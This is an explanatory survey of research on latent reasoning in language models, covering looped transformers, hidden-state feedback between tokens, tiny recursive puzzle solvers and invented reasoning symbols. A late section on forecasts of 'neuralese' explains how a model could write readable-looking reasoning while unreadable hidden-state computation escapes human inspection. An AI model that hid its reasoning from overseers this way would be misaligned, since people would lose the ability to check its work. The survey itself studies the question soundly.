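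Two details suggest that parallel reasoning did not cause the benefits. Fuzzy tokens, which contain almost no mixture, worked about as well as blends, scoring 76.7% on a single attempt and 97.4% over 32 attempts on GSM8K. The models also generally did best when they returned to ordinary tokens at test time. *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025) likewise uses blends mainly to widen exploration during training and uses ordinary tokens afterwards.

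### Where a merged search is enough

Reachability suits superposition unusually well because the search doesn't require a record of how it reached each node. Once C is in the thought, it doesn't matter whether the route went through A or B, so the model can merge the two lines of reasoning without losing necessary information.

Many other problems require the model to keep each line of reasoning separate. Suppose the model assumes x = 3 and derives y = 7 in one line, and assumes x = 5 and derives y = 11 in another. A plain sum of the vectors for these four facts doesn't show which y belongs to which x. The model could learn to store the pairs in separate directions, but each additional line would take up more of the vector, and the model would have to perform different operations on each line.

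Aswal and colleagues looked for something like this on GSM8K by counting the latent thoughts from which they could decode at least two different intermediate results. Such thoughts were rare in every model they tested. Latent thoughts in general clearly mattered to the answers, so a model can depend on latent steps while following what looks like a single line of calculation.

So far, parallel search has appeared to improve results only in small transformers trained to decide which nodes of a graph are reachable. GPT-2 shows similar patterns on the same type of puzzle but can solve the puzzles without the thoughts that contain them. None of these experiments shows that following several lines of reasoning in one vector helps a model solve more problems in mathematics or programming, where reasoning models are often used.

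## Repeating layers before each token

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it writes each token, a design researchers also call recurrent depth. This adds computation at each position, whereas continuous thoughts and blended tokens add positions after the question. A looped model can learn by predicting ordinary text, so it needs no worked solutions to compress, and developers can build in the loops from the start of pretraining.

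### One block, many passes

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduced Huginn, an open model with a typical layout. It stores eight layers. Two opening layers turn the text into vectors e, a shared block of four layers runs r times, and two closing layers turn the result into probabilities for the next token. On each pass, the block updates a state s:

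s_i = block(e, s_{i−1}) for i = 1, 2, …, r

The starting state s_0 consists of random numbers. The block receives e again on every pass, so each update can use both the problem and the latest result. Geiping and colleagues compare this to gradient descent, which improves a guess in small steps, using the data each time.

For each token, Huginn runs 2 opening layers, a shared block of 4 layers repeated r times, and 2 closing layers. It has 3.5 billion parameters: about 1.5 billion in the opening and closing layers, 1.5 billion in the shared block and 0.5 billion in the table of token vectors. It therefore does about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with 2 + 1.5r billion parameters.

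| Loops | Layers stored | Layers run per token | Parameters stored | Ordinary model with the same arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 3.5 billion | 3.5 billion |
| 4 | 8 | 20 | 3.5 billion | 8 billion |
| 8 | 8 | 36 | 3.5 billion | 14 billion |
| 32 | 8 | 132 | 3.5 billion | 50 billion |

Given 42 + 20 − 15, Huginn would run 132 layers before writing 47 if it looped 32 times. The 32-layer model that wrote out its steps ran 352 layers over eleven tokens.

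Looping loosens the restriction that the key-value cache places on ordinary models, because the whole block can use a late layer's result on the next pass, before the model writes a token. But after writing a token, Huginn discards its final state, s_r, and starts the next position from new random numbers. Coconut passes its state on, so its unwritten computation can grow with every continuous thought, whereas r limits how much computation a looped model can do between readable tokens. Because no position in a looped model depends on another's final state, training can process a whole text in parallel.

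The two designs can be combined. When Geiping and colleagues started each token from the previous token's final state, without further training, the state settled one or two passes sooner on average.

### What more loops did for Huginn

Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops at random during training so that the model would work with different numbers of loops. The average was 32, with many lower values and a few much higher ones. To save memory, they calculated corrections through only the last eight loops.

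The first two attempts failed. In one, the hidden states of all the tokens became nearly identical. In the other, the block learned to ignore the state from the previous pass, so the model predicted text no better with 32 loops than with one. The third attempt, with the normalisation steps rearranged and a lower learning rate, ran successfully for about 800 billion tokens.

More loops at test time helped on every kind of task, but by different amounts. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, accuracy rose from 34.9% with one loop to 57.2% with four, 66.1% with eight and 69.9% with 32. On GSM8K, Huginn solved none of the problems with one loop and 42.1% of them with 32, under lenient marking. It wrote out its steps in that test, so the loops added to written reasoning rather than replacing it.

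The useful number of loops also depended on how many examples the prompt contained. On harder science questions, accuracy stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops with no examples and after about 32 loops with 25 to 50 examples. Stopping early on easy tokens barely lowered quality. When the software stopped as soon as another loop barely changed the predicted probabilities, Huginn's score on a conversation test fell from 5.63 to 5.56. Questions about moral scenarios took 3.5 more loops on average than high-school mathematics, so the number of loops is at best a rough guide to how much calculation a question requires.

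Geiping and colleagues also trained an otherwise identical model that ran the shared block only once. After 180 billion training tokens, the looped model solved 10.2% of GSM8K problems, compared with 2.2% for the model without looping. The gap was smaller on SciQ, which mostly tests recall of scientific facts, where they scored 80.6% and 73.2%. This is good evidence that looping helps a model of a given size. But the looped model did about 14 times as much arithmetic per token at test time, which would also be enough to run a larger model without looping.

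Geiping and colleagues also plotted how the state at a single position changed from pass to pass, using the six directions in which the states varied most. Many states settled at a fixed point. The state for the "3" in a word problem about a three-egg omelette moved in an orbit, somewhat like the periodic patterns other researchers have found in ordinary networks trained on arithmetic. Some states drifted steadily in one direction, which the model could use to count its passes. Each pattern reappeared from different random starting states.

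The rotations suggest that Huginn may have learned ways of calculating that it wasn't shown. But the plots cover only selected tokens and can't establish that a rotation affects the answer. Aswal and colleagues' tests of Coconut on ProsQA showed that a model can have a suggestive pattern in its states but hardly use it.

### Ouro's learned exit

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained two larger-scale successors, called Ouro, on 7.7 trillion tokens. Apart from converting tokens to vectors and back, Ouro has no separate opening and closing layers, and it runs its entire stack four times. The 1.4-billion-parameter version therefore runs 96 layers using 24 stored ones, and the 2.6-billion version runs 192 using 48.

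Ouro can learn where to stop. After pass t, a small gate uses the hidden state to compute a probability λ_t of ending the loop. The probability of having stopped by pass n is

1 − (1 − λ_1)(1 − λ_2) … (1 − λ_n)

The software stops at the first pass where the cumulative probability of stopping reaches a chosen threshold. If the gate gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 on the first three passes, the cumulative probabilities are 0.10, 0.37 and about 0.75, so a threshold of 0.5 would end the loop after the third pass. Users can lower the threshold to save computation or raise it to allow more passes.

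Without further guidance, the gate learns to use the last pass every time. Later passes predict a little better, so training gives them more weight, which improves them further. Zhu, Wang and colleagues therefore reward the gate for spreading its probabilities across the passes. They then freeze the rest of the model and train the gate to continue only when another pass would lower the prediction loss by more than about 0.005.

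With all four passes, the Ouro base models came close to ordinary models about three times their size:

| Test | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.4% | 73.2% | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| GSM8K | 78.9% | 72.9% | 81.6% | 83.1% |
| MATH500 | 82.4% | 59.6% | 90.9% | 62.3% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.4% | 77.4% | 78.7% | 84.8% |

Parameter counts understate how much computation a looped model does, because it uses each parameter several times. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should compare Ouro 2.6B with an ordinary model of about 10.4 billion parameters. By that count, Ouro does more computation per token than the 8B model in the table.

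Multiplying parameters, passes and training tokens suggests that both Ouro models took less than half as much computation to train as the Qwen3 models they are compared with, which were trained on 36 trillion tokens. However, the teams also used different data, and Ouro's later training contained a lot of mathematics, code and worked solutions. Ouro 2.6B leads by 28 points on MATH500 but trails slightly on GSM8K, which may be due more to the training data than to looping.

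Zhu, Wang and colleagues also ran smaller, controlled experiments. Looped and ordinary models stored about the same amount of knowledge, roughly two bits per parameter, but the looped models were much better at combining facts. This fits Huginn's results, which improved relatively more on GSM8K than on recall.

### Spending the same computation without loops

Instead of repeating layers, a model can use the same computation to run additional layers, each with its own parameters. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) measured this trade-off in 116 training runs. Every model ran 20 layers per token. The ordinary models had 20 separate layers, while the looped ones had two opening layers, two closing layers and a shared block that ran two, four or eight times. For example, a four-layer block run four times gives 2 + 4 × 4 + 2 = 20 layers.

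Schwethelm and colleagues then estimated how many parameters an ordinary model would need to predict text equally well from the same training data:

effective parameters = N_once + r^0.46 × N_shared

Here N_once is the number of parameters the model uses once per token, and N_shared is the number in the repeated block. The exponent would be 1 if a block repeated r times were as good as r separate blocks, and 0 if repeating it didn't help at all. With four loops, 4^0.46 is about 1.9, so the shared block is worth nearly two separate blocks but takes as much compute to run as four. A looped model with 410 million parameters predicted text about as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary one with a billion.

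The gap persisted in a run with about 20 times as much computation, but its size depended on how the researchers trained the loops. Calculating corrections through only the last few passes, as Huginn's training did, lowered the exponent to 0.38. Giving the model several parallel streams of hidden states between loops raised it to 0.65.

Schwethelm and colleagues note that in earlier comparisons at equal computation, looped models did worse than ordinary models at predicting text and on factual knowledge, but as well or better on reasoning tests. *Closing the Loop* (2026) found a similar pattern, though less favourable to looping. On mathematics and reading comprehension, its looped model came within about a point of an ordinary model that had 2.7 times as many parameters and used the same computation per answer. The larger model was better at knowledge and common sense, and took less computation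 to train. The paper concludes that, with the same training data, looping saves parameters but not training computation.

These results concern dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent large models are mixtures of experts, whose layers contain many small networks, or experts, and use only a few for each token. Developers can therefore add parameters without adding much computation, which lets a looped model recover the capacity it would otherwise lose.

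*SMELT* (2026), from researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and elsewhere, uses this to match looped and ordinary models on computation, stored parameters and cache size at once. In one pair, the ordinary model has 12 layers, vectors of 1,280 numbers and 192 experts per layer. The looped model runs its middle six layers twice, for a total of 18 layer passes. To offset the extra passes, its vectors are cut to 1,056 numbers, and each layer gets 288 experts to make up for the lost parameters. The two models then match to within 4% on all three measures.

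Under these conditions, looping improved prediction. *SMELT* compared models of four sizes, the largest with 54 billion parameters outside the token table, and estimated how much computation looping saves when developers divide a computing budget optimally between model size and data. With 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, the looped models needed 7% to 10% less training computation to reach the same loss. With 10²¹, they needed 15% to 18% less, although the uncertainty ranges run from 8% to 28%. The looped models also scored higher on downstream tests than their lower loss would predict. Of the types of training text, code benefited most from looping.

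Gao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with Loopie, a mixture-of-experts model that uses two billion of its 20 billion parameters for each token. Loopie runs each of its 27 layers twice in a row. In a test on 800 billion training tokens, its average score on eight benchmarks passed that of an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model after about 600 billion tokens and stayed higher.

Gao and colleagues matched the two models on training time, although they call them compute-matched. They estimate that Loopie did about 42% more arithmetic per token. Training took no longer because Loopie stored fewer layers, which left memory for larger batches. This result shows a real saving for a developer with similar hardware, but it is weaker evidence that looping makes better use of each operation.

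### Why large models use few loops

The larger looped models use far fewer loops than Huginn:

| Model | Stored parameters | Repeated layers | Loops | Layers run per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 4 of 8 | 32 on average in training | 132 at 32 loops |
| Ouro 1.4B | 1.4 billion | All 24 | 8, later 4 | 96 at 4 loops |
| Ouro 2.6B | 2.6 billion | All 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Loopie-20B | 20 billion | All 27 | 2 | 54 |
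| Largest SMELT model | 54 billion, without the token table | 15 of 30 | 2 | 45 |

Each extra pass takes about as much computation as the one before but adds less. With an exponent of 0.46, a block run twice is worth about 1.4 blocks, and one run eight times is worth only 2.6. When *SMELT* kept computation fixed, extra passes also required narrower vectors. Its loss was 1.945 without looping, 1.926 with two passes, 1.939 with three and 1.936 with four. Gao and colleagues also found the largest marginal benefit at two passes.

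Long loops are also harder to train, because small disturbances can grow as they pass through the same layers again. Ouro began with eight loops, but its training loss repeatedly jumped, so Zhu, Wang and colleagues cut the number to four. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) also reports sudden jumps in loss that some runs never recovered from.

Running a model with many loops is slow because each pass has to wait for the previous one. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), standard software also stores separate keys and values for every pass, so the cache for a block run 32 times is 32 times as large as for a single pass. This can be a serious problem on phones and other devices with little memory, where having few parameters would otherwise be most useful. Huginn could reduce its cache by overwriting the entries from earlier passes, and it did no worse on the conversation test with room for only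 four passes.

The best number of loops varies and can be higher than two. *Parcae* (2026) kept the number of parameters fixed and found that the best average number of loops grows roughly as training computation to the power 0.40, so with ten times the computation, the best number is about 2.5 times as high. This result is useful when memory limits the size of a model, but it doesn't show that looping is better than using a larger model. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) fitted a formula in which five loops are best for a small mixture-of-experts model, even at a fixed training budget.

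For dense models at equal computation, looping mainly saves parameters. It also seems to favour reasoning over recall, but not by enough to give a consistent advantage over a larger ordinary model. In mixtures of experts, running some layers twice can also modestly improve efficiency. *SMELT* found this improvement even when the models compared had the same number of parameters.

The strongest of these models still need written reasoning. Loopie's reasoning version solved 92.1% of AIME 2024 problems, close to the 93.3% solved by the best ordinary model in the comparison, but its reinforcement learning allowed responses of up to 64,000 tokens. Ouro's reasoning versions were also trained on written solutions. Gao and colleagues say there is mixed evidence that loops contain a literal hidden chain of thought.

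### Solving puzzles without language

Huginn, Ouro and Loopie all learned from human text, so they can't show whether a system could learn to reason without it. Two small looped networks come closer to testing this. One is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, or HRM, which Guan Wang and others introduced in June 2025. It has 27 million parameters and learned to solve Sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI puzzles from about 1,000 examples. In an ARC-AGI puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid.

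HRM has a fast module for detailed calculations and a slower one that guides it. IBM's *What is a hierarchical reasoning model (HRM)?* traces this arrangement to ideas about the human brain. An outer loop repeats the whole process to refine the answer. The network reads and writes puzzle grids and has no human language to reason in. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) lists HRM's reported score on ARC-AGI-1 as 40.3%.

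ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, ran its own tests of HRM for *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). On puzzles it does not publish, HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize called the first result impressive for such a small model but did not consider the second material progress.

ARC Prize then changed or removed parts of HRM to find out what produced the result. Replacing the hierarchy of fast and slow modules with a transformer of similar size made little difference. The outer loop mattered a lot, especially during training. Practice on other puzzles helped only a little, and most of the performance came from learning the specific tasks in the evaluation. Training on altered copies of each puzzle was essential, but 300 copies were enough, compared with the 1,000 that HRM's developers had used.

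*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplifies HRM further with the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which replaces HRM's two networks with a single two-layer network of seven million parameters. TRM keeps a current answer y and a latent state z. It updates z several times using the puzzle, the answer and the previous z, then uses z to improve y. It can repeat this cycle up to 16 times. TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, higher than several large language models of the time, including DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

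Features other than the loop also contributed to these scores. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) tested a released version of TRM and found that voting over 1,000 samples added 10.75 percentage points. TRM also receives an identifier for each puzzle, and without the correct one its accuracy fell to zero. It therefore depends heavily on what it has learned about each puzzle, and can't simply read a new puzzle and work out the rule as a person would.

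HRM and TRM are still the closest of these experiments to reasoning learned without human text. Nobody gave them written steps to imitate, so they had to learn useful intermediate states from puzzles and correct answers. That supports part of Silver and Sutton's argument, within a narrow range. People supplied the puzzles and solutions, and engineers designed the networks' loops. Sudoku, mazes and small grid puzzles also have exact answers and need little knowledge of the world. Since neither network had language, the results don't show whether a system that could use language would do better without it.

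## Why text is easier to train, and attempts to remove the obstacle

Even the strongest looped models still reason in text, although a hidden state can hold far more information than a token. The main reason is probably the cost of training. Researchers have measured this cost, whereas the other common explanations rest mostly on argument.

### One pass or two thousand

During pretraining, the software already has the whole text, so it can feed in all the tokens of "42 + 20 = 62, 62 − 15 = 47" at once and compare the model's prediction at each position with the true next token. If the model predicts 61 after the first equals sign, the next position still receives the correct 62. This method, called teacher forcing, lets a single forward pass train every position in parallel.

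A hidden state that passes from one token to the next breaks this arrangement. The text doesn't record what the state at the equals sign should be, so the software has to compute it before starting on the next position. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PonderLM-2*, point out that a text of 2,048 tokens would then need 2,048 forward passes, one after another. The total arithmetic need not grow much, since each pass would handle only one position. But graphics processors are fast because they do many calculations at once, and most of their capacity would sit idle. Training also has to trace each correction back through the whole chain of states. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *T²MLR*, call exact training over all 2,048 tokens computationally intractable, even for models with up to about a billion parameters.

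Coconut avoided most of this difficulty by adding only a few continuous thoughts after pretraining. Looped models avoid it by starting fresh at each token.

### Examples, varied attempts and rounding

Text also comes with a huge supply of worked reasoning. In *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a 2025 post, Rauno Arike argues that this makes natural language a strong "local optimum", a solution that is hard to leave because the first steps away from it make performance worse. A model that has read millions of written solutions can already reason in words when reinforcement learning begins. No such collection of solutions exists in vectors. How much this matters is less certain. Coconut learned almost nothing useful without written solutions to guide it, but LOTUS still solved most of GSM8K when its latent training used only final answers.

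A reader replying to Arike's post adds that people or models can edit written reasoning. They could insert a sentence pointing out a mistake, let the model continue from there, and train on the new version if the answer improves. It is unclear how to do this with a chain of vectors.

Text has another possible advantage in reinforcement learning, because sampling tokens produces the varied attempts that this training needs. Latent steps, like plain blends of tokens, can lack this variety. In the Coconut-style design that *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs* (2025) describes, latent steps involve no randomness, so sixteen attempts at 42 + 20 − 15 would go through identical latent steps and could differ only in the text that follows. Training could still adjust the latent steps through their effect on that text, but it could not compare how well different latent steps worked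 across those attempts. This limitation follows from the design, but how much it slows learning is conjecture. It is fixable, since Butt and colleagues restored variety by adding random noise to blended tokens.

Tokens may also stop small errors from building up. Suppose a network stores 62 as a number that is off by 0.001, and each later step makes the error 10% larger. After 100 steps, the error is about 14. Rounding to the nearest whole number after each step would remove the error each time. Writing a token has a similar effect, because slightly different hidden states all lead to the same "62". Arike mentions error correction only as a possible argument and doesn't measure it. Rounding can also make an error larger. If a model gives 63 a slightly higher probability than 62 and writes "63", it passes on an error of a full unit.

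### Sending the hidden state back with the token

The full-bandwidth transformer from Wang and colleagues tries to get around the training obstacle without giving up text. The model still writes a token at every step, but its top-layer hidden state now goes back to the first layer along with that token. This is latent feedback. If e_t is the new token's vector and h_{t−1} is the hidden state that produced it, the next input is

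input_t = (W_H h_{t−1}) ⊙ σ(W_G e_t)

W_H and W_G are learned matrices, σ turns each number into one between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The first part is computed from the hidden state, and the second, computed from the token, sets how much of each entry gets through. If the first part is (4, −2) and the second is (0.9, 0.1), the input is (3.6, −0.2).

Wang and colleagues chose this lopsided formula because they feared that ignoring the hidden state would otherwise be the easiest thing for the model to learn. In a smaller experiment, though, they saw no sign of this even when they simply added the two parts. The formula needs only two extra matrix multiplications per token. In a speed test with one request at a time, latent feedback slowed generation by 2.3%.

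For training, several parallel passes over the same text stand in for the long chain:

1. The first pass is an ordinary one, with tokens as the only input.
2. The software shifts the top-layer states one position to the right, combines them with the known tokens, and runs all positions again.
3. Any further pass does the same with the states from the pass before.

Take the opening tokens "42 + 20". On the second pass, the position of the 20 receives a state from the plus sign that was computed without feedback. On the third pass, it receives a state from the plus sign that already includes feedback from the 42. So K passes train the model on chains of K − 1 feedback steps. Every pass has to predict the next token, and the total loss is

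loss = loss_1 + (loss_2 + … + loss_K) / (K − 1)

The first term keeps the model able to work without feedback, which it needs when it reads a prompt in a single pass.

This method, known as Jacobi iteration, eventually gives the exact states. Each pass settles at least one more position, from left to right, so a text of T tokens needs at most T passes. Running all T passes would save nothing, but in practice the states almost stop changing after about three passes. Wang and colleagues say the exact reason is unclear, but suggest that this happens because the tokens stay fixed while only the hidden states change, and because every pass has its own loss.

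### A late start and a fragile recipe

Extra passes are expensive. On eight of Nvidia's B200 processors, a training step took 0.36 seconds with one pass, 0.75 with two and 1.13 with three. Wang and colleagues therefore spent the first 75% of training on ordinary single passes. In a run on 200 billion tokens, the next 22% used two passes and the last 3% used three, for an average of

0.75 × 1 + 0.22 × 2 + 0.03 × 3 = 1.28 passes

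Those few three-pass batches had a surprisingly large effect. A model trained with only one and two passes worked well at the depth it was trained on, but its loss and hidden states became unstable when the researchers applied feedback more times. This is a serious fault because a long answer needs hundreds of feedback steps. When 3% of batches used three passes, the loss stayed flat through 30 steps, and a longer test found no breakdown after 1,000 steps.

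The same recipe failed when the training run grew to 400 billion tokens. Using either four passes in the last stage or three passes throughout the final quarter fixed the problem. Wang and colleagues describe their schedule as a heuristic, so a larger model may well need a different one.

These tests also bear on whether tokens control errors. The text was fixed, so every position received the correct token, but the unstable model's hidden states still went wrong. Supplying exact tokens alongside a vector is evidently not enough to keep the vector stable. The experiment did not round the hidden state itself, so it can't show how much rounding would help.

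### What the feedback bought

All the main models have about a billion parameters. The table shows Wang and colleagues' results after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The feedback model learned from 400 billion tokens with an average of 1.5 passes. On the programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP, a problem counts as solved if at least one of three attempts works.

| Test | Ordinary model, 400 billion tokens | Feedback model, feedback off | Feedback on | Feedback on, extra pass over the prompt | Ordinary model, 1 trillion tokens |
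|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4% | 68.1% | 70.7% | 73.1% | 70.1% |
| MATH-500 | 46.4% | 45.4% | 49.0% | 48.8% | 47.4% |
| HumanEval | 44.9% | 45.7% | 46.4% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| MBPP | 40.3% | 40.2% | 41.4% | 42.3% | 41.9% |

Turning on feedback in the same network raised scores by 0.7 to 3.6 points, so the gain doesn't come only from the extra training. But the margins are small. On MATH-500, the feedback model solved eight more of the 500 problems than the ordinary model trained on a trillion tokens. The feedback models also had three passes over the instruction-tuning text, compared with one for the ordinary models. Before instruction tuning, feedback did not consistently improve MATH-500 scores.

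Wang and colleagues estimate that the method helps roughly as much as training on 1.5 times as many tokens, but a run on 400 billion tokens with 1.5 passes takes about as much computation as an ordinary run on 600 billion. By that measure, a developer with plenty of good text could get a similar result from an ordinary model with the same amount of computation. The schedule with 1.28 passes would use about 15% less computation than the ordinary run if the equivalence holds for it too. The method is more attractive to developers who are running out of good text, or who expect to use a model so heavily that a small improvement in each answer justifies extra training.

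The feedback leaves the number of layers that run in sequence essentially unchanged, but it lets even the first layer use results from the top of the network. Wang and colleagues checked this with short programs that set a variable to 0 or 1 and then ran through irrelevant lines. Every program ended with the same token, a colon, so without feedback a simple probe of the first layer's input at that token could not recover the variable's value. With one step of feedback, the probe was right every time. They caution that a probe can find information that the model doesn't use.

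If a model does more of its reasoning in hidden states, it might need to write less. Without worked examples in the prompt, the base models often wrote shorter solutions to MATH-500 problems. Across the wider set of tests, the changes were small and mixed. The median response fell from 486 to 467 tokens on MATH-500 and from 231 to 224 on GSM8K, but rose from 96 to 108 on HumanEval. The shortening also weakened after instruction tuning. Wang and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that tuning on examples of ordinary token-by-token reasoning taught the model to write everything out again.

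Feedback also complicates some routine engineering. An ordinary model can rebuild its cache from the text in one parallel pass, which is useful when someone resumes an old conversation. With feedback, one pass isn't enough, because the cache also depends on the hidden states that were fed back. In a test on four solutions, three parallel passes rebuilt the cache with an error of about 1.2%, and the most likely next token was the same at 99.88% of positions. Feedback also doesn't yet work with techniques that generate several tokens at once, because each token needs the hidden state from the one before.

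### Two other places to put the state

Cai and colleagues take a hidden state from a late middle layer and add it, through a learned gate, at an earlier middle layer when the model processes the next token. They cite evidence that middle layers do the most abstract work, while the last layers prepare the model to choose a word.

In a 30-layer model with 135 million parameters, sending the state from layer 18 back to layer 13 gave an average of 44.1% on seven tests. Sending it from layer 30 back to layer 1 gave 43.4%, and an ordinary model scored 42.8%. Using six layers at the start or end of the network gave no clear benefit. These results suggest that the full-bandwidth transformer may not use the best route, but the differences are small, and Cai and colleagues have not yet measured how much results vary between training runs. Nobody has compared the two designs at the larger scale.

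Their training runs the middle layers for 16 rounds, processing all positions in parallel, and traces corrections through the last four rounds. To check this approximation, they also trained models one position at a time. For the billion-parameter model, the loss was 3.110 with parallel training and 3.115 with sequential training, compared with 3.156 for an ordinary transformer. This supports calculating the states in parallel. But the sequential version also traced corrections through only four steps, to keep the computation manageable, so the comparison can't show what the model would learn if corrections were traced through more steps.

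This training takes two to four times as long as usual. When Cai and colleagues gave the ordinary 135-million-parameter model the same training time, it scored 45.3%, higher than the recurrent one. The recurrent design may still be worthwhile once trained, because it slows generation by at most about 8%. It can also be added to an existing model. After fine-tuning on mathematical reasoning, a 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 39.9% of GSM8K with the new connection and 35.8% without it. On MATH-500, the scores were 18.0% and 12.8%.

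PonderLM-2, by Zeng and colleagues, comes closer to Coconut. After each token, the model takes its last hidden state as an extra input and processes it before predicting the next token. Unlike Coconut, it learns to do this from ordinary text during pretraining. A 1.4-billion-parameter version trained on 300 billion tokens averaged 58.5% on nine tests, compared with 54.1% for an ordinary model of the same size and 57.3% for one twice as large. The larger model is the fairer comparison because PonderLM-2 runs its network twice per token.

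PonderLM-2 also matched the ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter model with 62% fewer training tokens. But it processes the text once and then runs two or three rounds over a sequence twice as long, so each token takes at least five times the usual arithmetic. Even with fewer tokens, training takes nearly twice as much arithmetic in total.

| Design | Where the hidden state goes | Extra cost in training | Extra cost in use |
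|---|---|---|---|
| Full-bandwidth transformer | To the first layer, combined with the next token | 1.28 to 1.5 passes on average | About 2% slower |
| Middle-layer recurrence | To an earlier middle layer of the next token | 2 to 4 times the training time | Up to 8% slower |
| PonderLM-2 | To the first layer, as an extra input after each token | At least 5 times the arithmetic per token | Two passes per token and a cache twice as large |

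All three mainly improve performance for a given amount of text or model size. None has been clearly shown to use training computation more efficiently than an ordinary transformer. The field is moving quickly, though. Wang and colleagues list several similar designs from 2026, and *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) followed in September.

### Forecasts of a move away from text

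*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, imagines a leading AI company adopting neuralese in 2027. Part of its reasoning, which Arike quotes, compares the few bits in a token with the thousands of numbers in a hidden state. The forecast can't be judged yet because the date hasn't arrived. Published research has moved in the direction the scenario describes, since models can now learn token-to-token feedback during pretraining with moderately more computation. But these models are far smaller than the one in the scenario, and they have gained far less.

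Fabien Roger posed a more exact question in his prediction market, "Will early transformative AIs primarily use text?" He counts a system as reasoning in text if it meets two conditions. It must use at least a million serial operations to produce an answer, and every path of more than 100,000 heavy operations, such as matrix multiplications, must pass through something people can understand, such as tokens. The market stood at 47% when Arike wrote his post. It can't be settled until people agree that transformative AI exists.

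Arike uses a stricter limit of 10,000 operations and counts about five per layer. One forward pass therefore takes about 470 operations in the 94-layer model Qwen3-235B and about 960 in Ouro, which has 192 layers. Both are well below either limit. The full-bandwidth transformer has 24 layers, or about 120 operations per token. It writes a readable token at every step, but its hidden state also passes from token to token without going through text, so the operations add up across tokens. It would exceed Arike's limit after about 83 tokens and Roger's after about 830. A model could therefore produce an ordinary-looking chain of thought and still fail Roger's test.

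Arike's post gives six arguments for a move to neuralese and seven against, and ends without a confident prediction. He is slightly more optimistic about text than the market was. Besides the cost of training, he points out that developers and customers value readable reasoning because it helps them find faults. He also notes that deeper passes take longer, so a training run of fixed length can process fewer batches, and larger batches make up for this only up to a point.

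His most important argument on the other side concerns reinforcement learning. A model has to generate its attempts one token at a time anyway, so carrying a hidden state along costs little extra. Suppose recurrence makes pretraining k times as expensive, leaves the cost of reinforcement learning unchanged, and reinforcement learning originally took a share s of the computation. The total cost rises by a factor of

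k (1 − s) + s

With k = 3, the factor is almost 3 when reinforcement learning takes 1% of the computation, 2 when it takes half, and 1.2 when it takes 90%. Arike writes that until recently AI companies used about 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for later training, but that xAI's announcement of Grok 4 seemed to imply equal amounts for the two.

Arike wrote that no way around the training obstacle had worked at scale. That is still a fair description of feedback between tokens, since the experiments here stop at about one or two billion parameters. He also thought that past failures with small changes to the transformer pointed towards a drastically different architecture. That now looks less likely, because the full-bandwidth transformer adds only two matrices to an ordinary one.

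The reinforcement-learning argument remains untested in these designs. Cai and colleagues agree that a model could save the exact hidden states while it generates an attempt and reuse them in training, but they leave this to future work. Wang and colleagues point out that if training has changed the model since it wrote an attempt, the saved states are out of date, and recomputing them exactly means going through the attempt one token at a time. Three parallel passes gave a good approximation of how likely the model was to write a given text, but Wang and colleagues have not yet used this approximation to train a model with reinforcement learning.

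## Invented symbols and reasoning text that drifts from ordinary language

A model can reason in text that people can't read while still writing one token at a time, which keeps all the training advantages of writing this way. Engineers can do this deliberately by giving a model new symbols to reason with. It may also happen unintentionally, because outcome reinforcement learning rewards the answer and doesn't constrain the wording of the reasoning.

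### Sixty-four symbols with no assigned meaning

In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) added 64 new tokens, labelled with letters, to the vocabularies of existing language models. The vectors for these tokens start as random numbers, so at first the tokens mean nothing to the model. After training, the model responds to a question by writing a string of up to 128 of these tokens, which the researchers call an Abstract Chain-of-Thought, and then a reply in ordinary text.

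Training begins with a warm-up of three rounds, each with two steps. In the first step, the model processes a question, a written solution, a string of symbols and the answer, in that order. The symbols can attend to the written solution, but the answer can attend only to the question and the symbols, so anything it needs from the solution has to pass through the hidden states at the symbols. The symbols are random in the first round, and the model chooses them in later rounds. In the second step, the model produces symbols from the question alone, then trains on those symbols followed by the correct answer. After the warm-up, the model is trained with reinforcement learning, in which another language model scores its replies.

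These are the results for Qwen3-8B on two sets of competition mathematics. The token counts include both the reasoning and the reply.

| Training | MATH-500 | Tokens | AIME 2025 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 1,205 | 23.3% | 3,981 |
| Answers only | 85.8% | 394 | 18.9% | 2,745 |
| Gradual deletion of written steps | 88.6% | 169 | – | – |
| Written steps, then reinforcement learning | 92.6% | 1,671 | 25.6% | 9,343 |
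| Symbols, reinforcement learning only | 82.0% | 118 | 18.9% | 2,849 |
| Symbols, warm-up only | 88.0% | 173 | 20.0% | 2,195 |
| Symbols, warm-up and reinforcement learning | 90.8% | 144 | 24.4% | 3,438 |

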